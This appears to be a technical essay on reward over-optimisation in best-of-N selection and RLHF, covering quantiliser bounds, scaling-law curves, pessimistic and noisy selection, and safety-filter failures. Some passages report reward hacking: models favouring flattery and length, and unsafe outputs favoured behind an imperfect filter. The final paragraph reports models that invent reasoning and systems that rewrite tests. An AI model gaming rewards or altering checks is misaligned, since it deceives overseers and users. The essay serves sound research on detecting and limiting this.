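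### Best-of-N as an approximate quantiliser

Best-of-N resembles a quantiliser with q = 1/N. An output's percentile under γ, u, runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The winner of N independent draws ranks below u only if every draw does, which has probability u^N. An output at percentile u is therefore N · u^(N−1) times as common under best-of-N as under γ.

This density ratio reaches N at the top percentile, like that of a 1/N-quantiliser, but declines smoothly at lower percentiles instead of dropping to zero at a cut-off. Best-of-10 takes about 65 per cent of its outputs from the top tenth of γ and the rest from below it.

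The KL divergence is the winner's average value of ln(N · u^(N−1)). Since ln u averages −1/N for the winner, this comes to

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

If some outputs have equal scores, the divergence can be smaller but not larger.

| N | Highest density ratio, both methods | KL, best-of-N | KL, 1/N-quantiliser | Chi-squared, best-of-N | Chi-squared, 1/N-quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 4.3 | 9 |
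| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 49 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 499 | 999 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Best-of-N stays closer to γ by both divergences, but it also selects less strongly. A quantiliser with q = 2/(N + 1) has the same average percentile as best-of-N. For N = 10, q is about 0.18, so no output becomes more than 5.5 times as common as under γ. A rare disaster can therefore become only about half as common under this quantiliser as under best-of-N.

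### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the true value changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of outputs in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a version of GPT-3 against each one.

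The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. These curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The team fitted the numbers a and b separately for each method and reward model. The number a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly it disappears.

For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 outputs, is still 1.16 with 60,000, and falls back to its starting level at about 200 billion. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain disappears when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

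The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it at up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, so it did not over-optimise sooner.

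### Which part of the curve is regressional?

If the true value and the error are independent and normal with equal spread, the best KL-penalised policy has a true value proportional to d. The gold score, with no b term, and the proxy score would then both follow straight lines. The proxy line would be steeper, and the gap between the lines would be the regressional shortfall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and *a* to regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the *b* term to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the outputs away from those the reward model was trained on.

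This distinction matters when developers collect new human judgements during training and update the reward model. The paper calculates that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b · d · ln k. New judgements reduce the loss from unfamiliar outputs, but they don't change a, so the regressional shortfall stays the same. The paper does not test this calculation, which assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up.

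### What the KL penalty changed

In the team's reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. The team warns that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

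Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-chosen change can affect both a great deal. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a different amount of optimisation with each method. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

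### Why light tails do not prevent a decline

Kwa and colleagues tested reward models and found mostly evidence of light tails. They suspect that the gold score fell because the errors depended on the true value, which can cause a decline even when the proxy has an upper limit.

Suppose an output's true value equals its percentile up to the 95th, but every output above that has a true value of 0. The proxy is the percentile, so it never exceeds 1 and has no extreme values. Its correlation with the true value is 0.73.

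| N | Mean true value under best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

Best-of-20 is already worse than a random output. No score is extreme, but the highest-ranked outputs are all bad ones.

Length could cause a milder version of this. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton report that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, an authoritative tone and elaborate formatting as similar features. These features are easier to produce than a better answer, so optimisation tends to increase them. An answer with too much of any of them is worse and more overrated, so the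 reward model's error depends on the answer's true value.

### How the loss depends on N and on coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how much worse best-of-N can do than a good policy P*. The bound depends on ε, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary outputs, and C, the average density ratio of P*, which equals 1 + χ² and is low when coverage is good.

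If true values lie between 0 and 1, then apart from constants and logarithms the loss is at most

C/N + ε · √N.

The C/N term is the risk that none of the N draws is good enough, so it shrinks as N grows. The other term is the harm from errors in the reward model. It follows from the chi-squared bound, because 1 + χ² is never more than N for best-of-N. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are:

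| N | Too few good outputs | Reward model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At N = 10,000 the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which best-of-N loses about ε · √N, since a growing upper bound does not prove that the loss itself grows. They show that even with the best choice of N, the worst-case loss of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε.

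Best-of-N does better if P*'s maximum density ratio is low, as well as its average. This happens when every answer is either right or wrong. For example, if the base model is right once in 20 attempts, a policy that gives only right answers, in their usual proportions, makes each of them 20 times as common. The maximum and average ratios are then equal, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

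### Pessimism when choosing an output

The number N has two functions in best-of-N. Drawing more outputs gives the system more good ones to choose from, but also makes it select harder. *InferenceTimePessimism*, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates these functions. It applies a chi-squared penalty at the moment of choosing, without retraining the language model:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
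2. Give each output a weight of (U − λ)/β, or zero if its score U is below λ. Choose λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a fresh set of draws one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The weight is the intended density ratio. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the weight is never much above 1/β, so the method also has an approximate density-ratio cap. Drawing more outputs makes the system follow these weights more accurately but doesn't raise the cap. A KL penalty with the same β could require a density ratio as high as e^(1/β), and the system might need about that many draws to apply the penalty this way.

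Apart from constants, the loss compared with P* is at most

ε · √C + β · C + ε²/β.

The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. In the example, β is 0.0025 and each term is 0.04. The total is 0.12, compared with 0.22 for best-of-N with N near its best value. No method can guarantee a loss that is smaller by more than a constant factor. But developers seldom know C or ε, so they have to find a suitable β by experiment.

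Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general exam (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer from the base model, Phi-3-Mini. The columns are four reward models, from smallest to largest.

| Task and method | OASST | Gemma | Llama | Armo |
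|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gain came with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N made the answers worse. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the team used the best β for each setting but fixed N at 8,192. The team suspects that the differences were small because every answer in these tasks was either right or wrong.

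### Choosing N from a sample of true values

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the point at which stronger selection stops helping. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true values, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and calculates the N at which the average true value stops changing. In the example where every output above the 95th percentile is worthless, it would give 3.9, which rounds to the correct answer of 4.

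They support this with a theorem that, as N grows, the average true value either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true value, but it fails for some of these. Suppose outputs have a true value of 1 if their reward model score is below the 90th percentile or between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and 0 otherwise. The average true value under best-of-N is then 0.90 at N = 1, 0.05 at N = 50, 0.94 at N = 5,000 and almost zero at N = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if the true value changes direction at most once as the percentile rises. Otherwise, HedgeTune could stop at the wrong turning point.

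The same algorithm can tune two softer versions of best-of-N:

- *Soft best-of-N* draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). With λ = 0 it picks any of them with equal probability, and with a very large λ it becomes ordinary best-of-N.
- *Best-of-Poisson* chooses the number of draws at random and keeps the highest-scoring output. When scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

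In a controlled test, the team generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true value among the top 5 per cent of scores. From about N = 50 upwards, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave a true value about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-N.

A more realistic test used small reward models trained on a larger one's judgements, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong in some runs. Some runs showed a decline, which tuning avoided. In others, the proxy was misleading from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

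These results show what a developer can gain by knowing the true values of a sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these values from a more expensive reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. The "true" values then contain that evaluator's errors, and HedgeTune will not detect any errors that the evaluator shares with the proxy.

### Adding noise to the selection

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury, August 2026) proposed adding random noise to each score before choosing the highest. The original purpose was to protect the people whose judgements trained the reward model, since an outsider could otherwise learn about those judgements from the selected outputs. The noise also limits over-optimisation.

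Gumbel noise, which has a skewed bell-shaped distribution with scale σ, is added to each score. Choosing the highest noisy score then gives exactly the same probabilities as soft best-of-N with λ = 1/σ. As the number of draws grows, the system approaches the best policy under a KL penalty of strength σ, so selection does not keep getting stronger.

Jain and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors are normally distributed with variance s², the average error of the selected output approaches s²/σ. Under plain best-of-N, this error keeps growing.

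Limiting the error can also limit the gain. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and standard normal, and σ is 0.5. With unlimited draws, the selected output has an average error of 2 and an average true value of 2. Plain best-of-N reaches the same averages at about 250 draws, and its true value keeps rising with more draws. The noise therefore reduces the true value in cases like this, where harder selection would keep raising it, but helps where harder selection would lower it.

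Their experiments show this trade-off. They used Huang and colleagues' set-up, base model and reward models, but with N = 4,096. Averaged over the twelve combinations of task and reward model, plain best-of-N raised accuracy by 2.0 per cent and the noisy version by 3.7 per cent. The noisy version did worse in seven of the twelve, but its worst result was a gain of 0.3 per cent, compared with a loss of 12.7 per cent for plain best-of-N.

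That loss came from the Llama reward model on MMLU. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al.) reports a similar experiment with the same combination, in which plain best-of-N produced a gain of 25.4 per cent. Such a large difference suggests that results for a single combination are not very reliable.

Jain and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable amount of noise and enough draws, the loss matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. The proof assumes normally distributed errors. Huang and colleagues note that, without such an assumption, a KL penalty can miss that guarantee whatever its strength. The number of draws needed also grows exponentially as the noise shrinks.

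### Selecting behind an imperfect safety filter

Some systems first remove outputs that a safety model considers harmful and then pick the highest-scoring of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, August 2026) shows that this can fail because the filter passes a few unsafe outputs by mistake, which best-of-N may then favour.

The risk depends on how the scores of these unsafe outputs compare with those of the safe ones, particularly among the highest scores. Suppose 1 per cent of all draws are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and score higher than any safe output. The system then returns an unsafe output at least 63 per cent of the time at N = 100, and at least 99 per cent of the time at N = 500. This can happen even when the filter's average error is very small.

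The team tested for the problem on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For each prompt, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses, Llama Guard filtered them, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen response was safe.

| Chosen response | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| N = 1 | 9.1% |
| N = 256, Beaver reward model | 13.4% |
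| N = 256, Skywork reward model | 6.8% |

Selecting harder made unsafe responses more common with the Beaver reward model but less common with the Skywork reward model, although the responses and the filter were the same. Almost all of the difference came from prompts where both safe and unsafe responses had passed the filter. On these prompts, the selected response was unsafe in 11.7 per cent of cases with Beaver and 5.3 per cent with Skywork.

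Wachi and colleagues also tested a chi-squared penalty that keeps the system close to the distribution of outputs that pass the filter. If a share κ of that distribution is unsafe, they prove that the final share differs from κ by at most

√(χ² · κ · (1 − κ)).

This limit does not depend on N. For κ = 2.5 per cent and a chi-squared divergence of 9, it allows an unsafe share of up to 49 per cent. A 0.1-quantiliser has the same divergence, but its density-ratio cap gives a tighter limit of 25 per cent.

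A system that does no selection still returns unsafe outputs at the rate κ. A restriction can therefore stop selection from making the filter's mistakes much more common, but it cannot remove them. It can also prevent a good reward model from helping. With Skywork, the penalised method returned unsafe responses in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.8 per cent for ordinary best-of-N. A developer who wants a rate below κ needs a better filter or a reward model that ranks safe responses higher.

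### Restrictions during training

In reinforcement learning, a developer can apply a restriction through the value estimates that guide training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that lowers the estimated value of actions that the original behaviour does not support. Training then favours supported actions over the others, much as conservative Q-learning does with logged behaviour. The paper proves that the resulting policy uses only supported actions, so the reward model does not have to score responses that contain unsupported ones.

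This targets errors caused by extrapolation but, like any support constraint, does not limit the density ratio. If each action is a single token, the ratio for a whole response can be large. A response of 100 tokens, each with a 10 per cent chance under the original model, has a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Every token is supported, but a policy that always wrote this response would be extremely far from the original model.

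Standard descriptions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, including Wang and colleagues', still include the KL penalty. They don't show how strong the penalty is in any particular system, and a developer can set it to zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did so in most of their experiments because the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The penalty also requires extra computation, because the original model has to calculate the probability of every output.

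The case for a penalty depends partly on where the reward comes from. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. This may leave fewer scoring errors for the penalty to guard against. A strict limit on how far the model moves from the original may also do more harm, because the original model may rarely produce correct solutions to hard problems.

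These checks can still fail. Wang and colleagues describe models that guess the answer and invent the reasoning, and systems that rewrite the tests when they have access to the files. A KL limit stops a policy from always rewriting the tests only if the original model would rewrite them extremely rarely.
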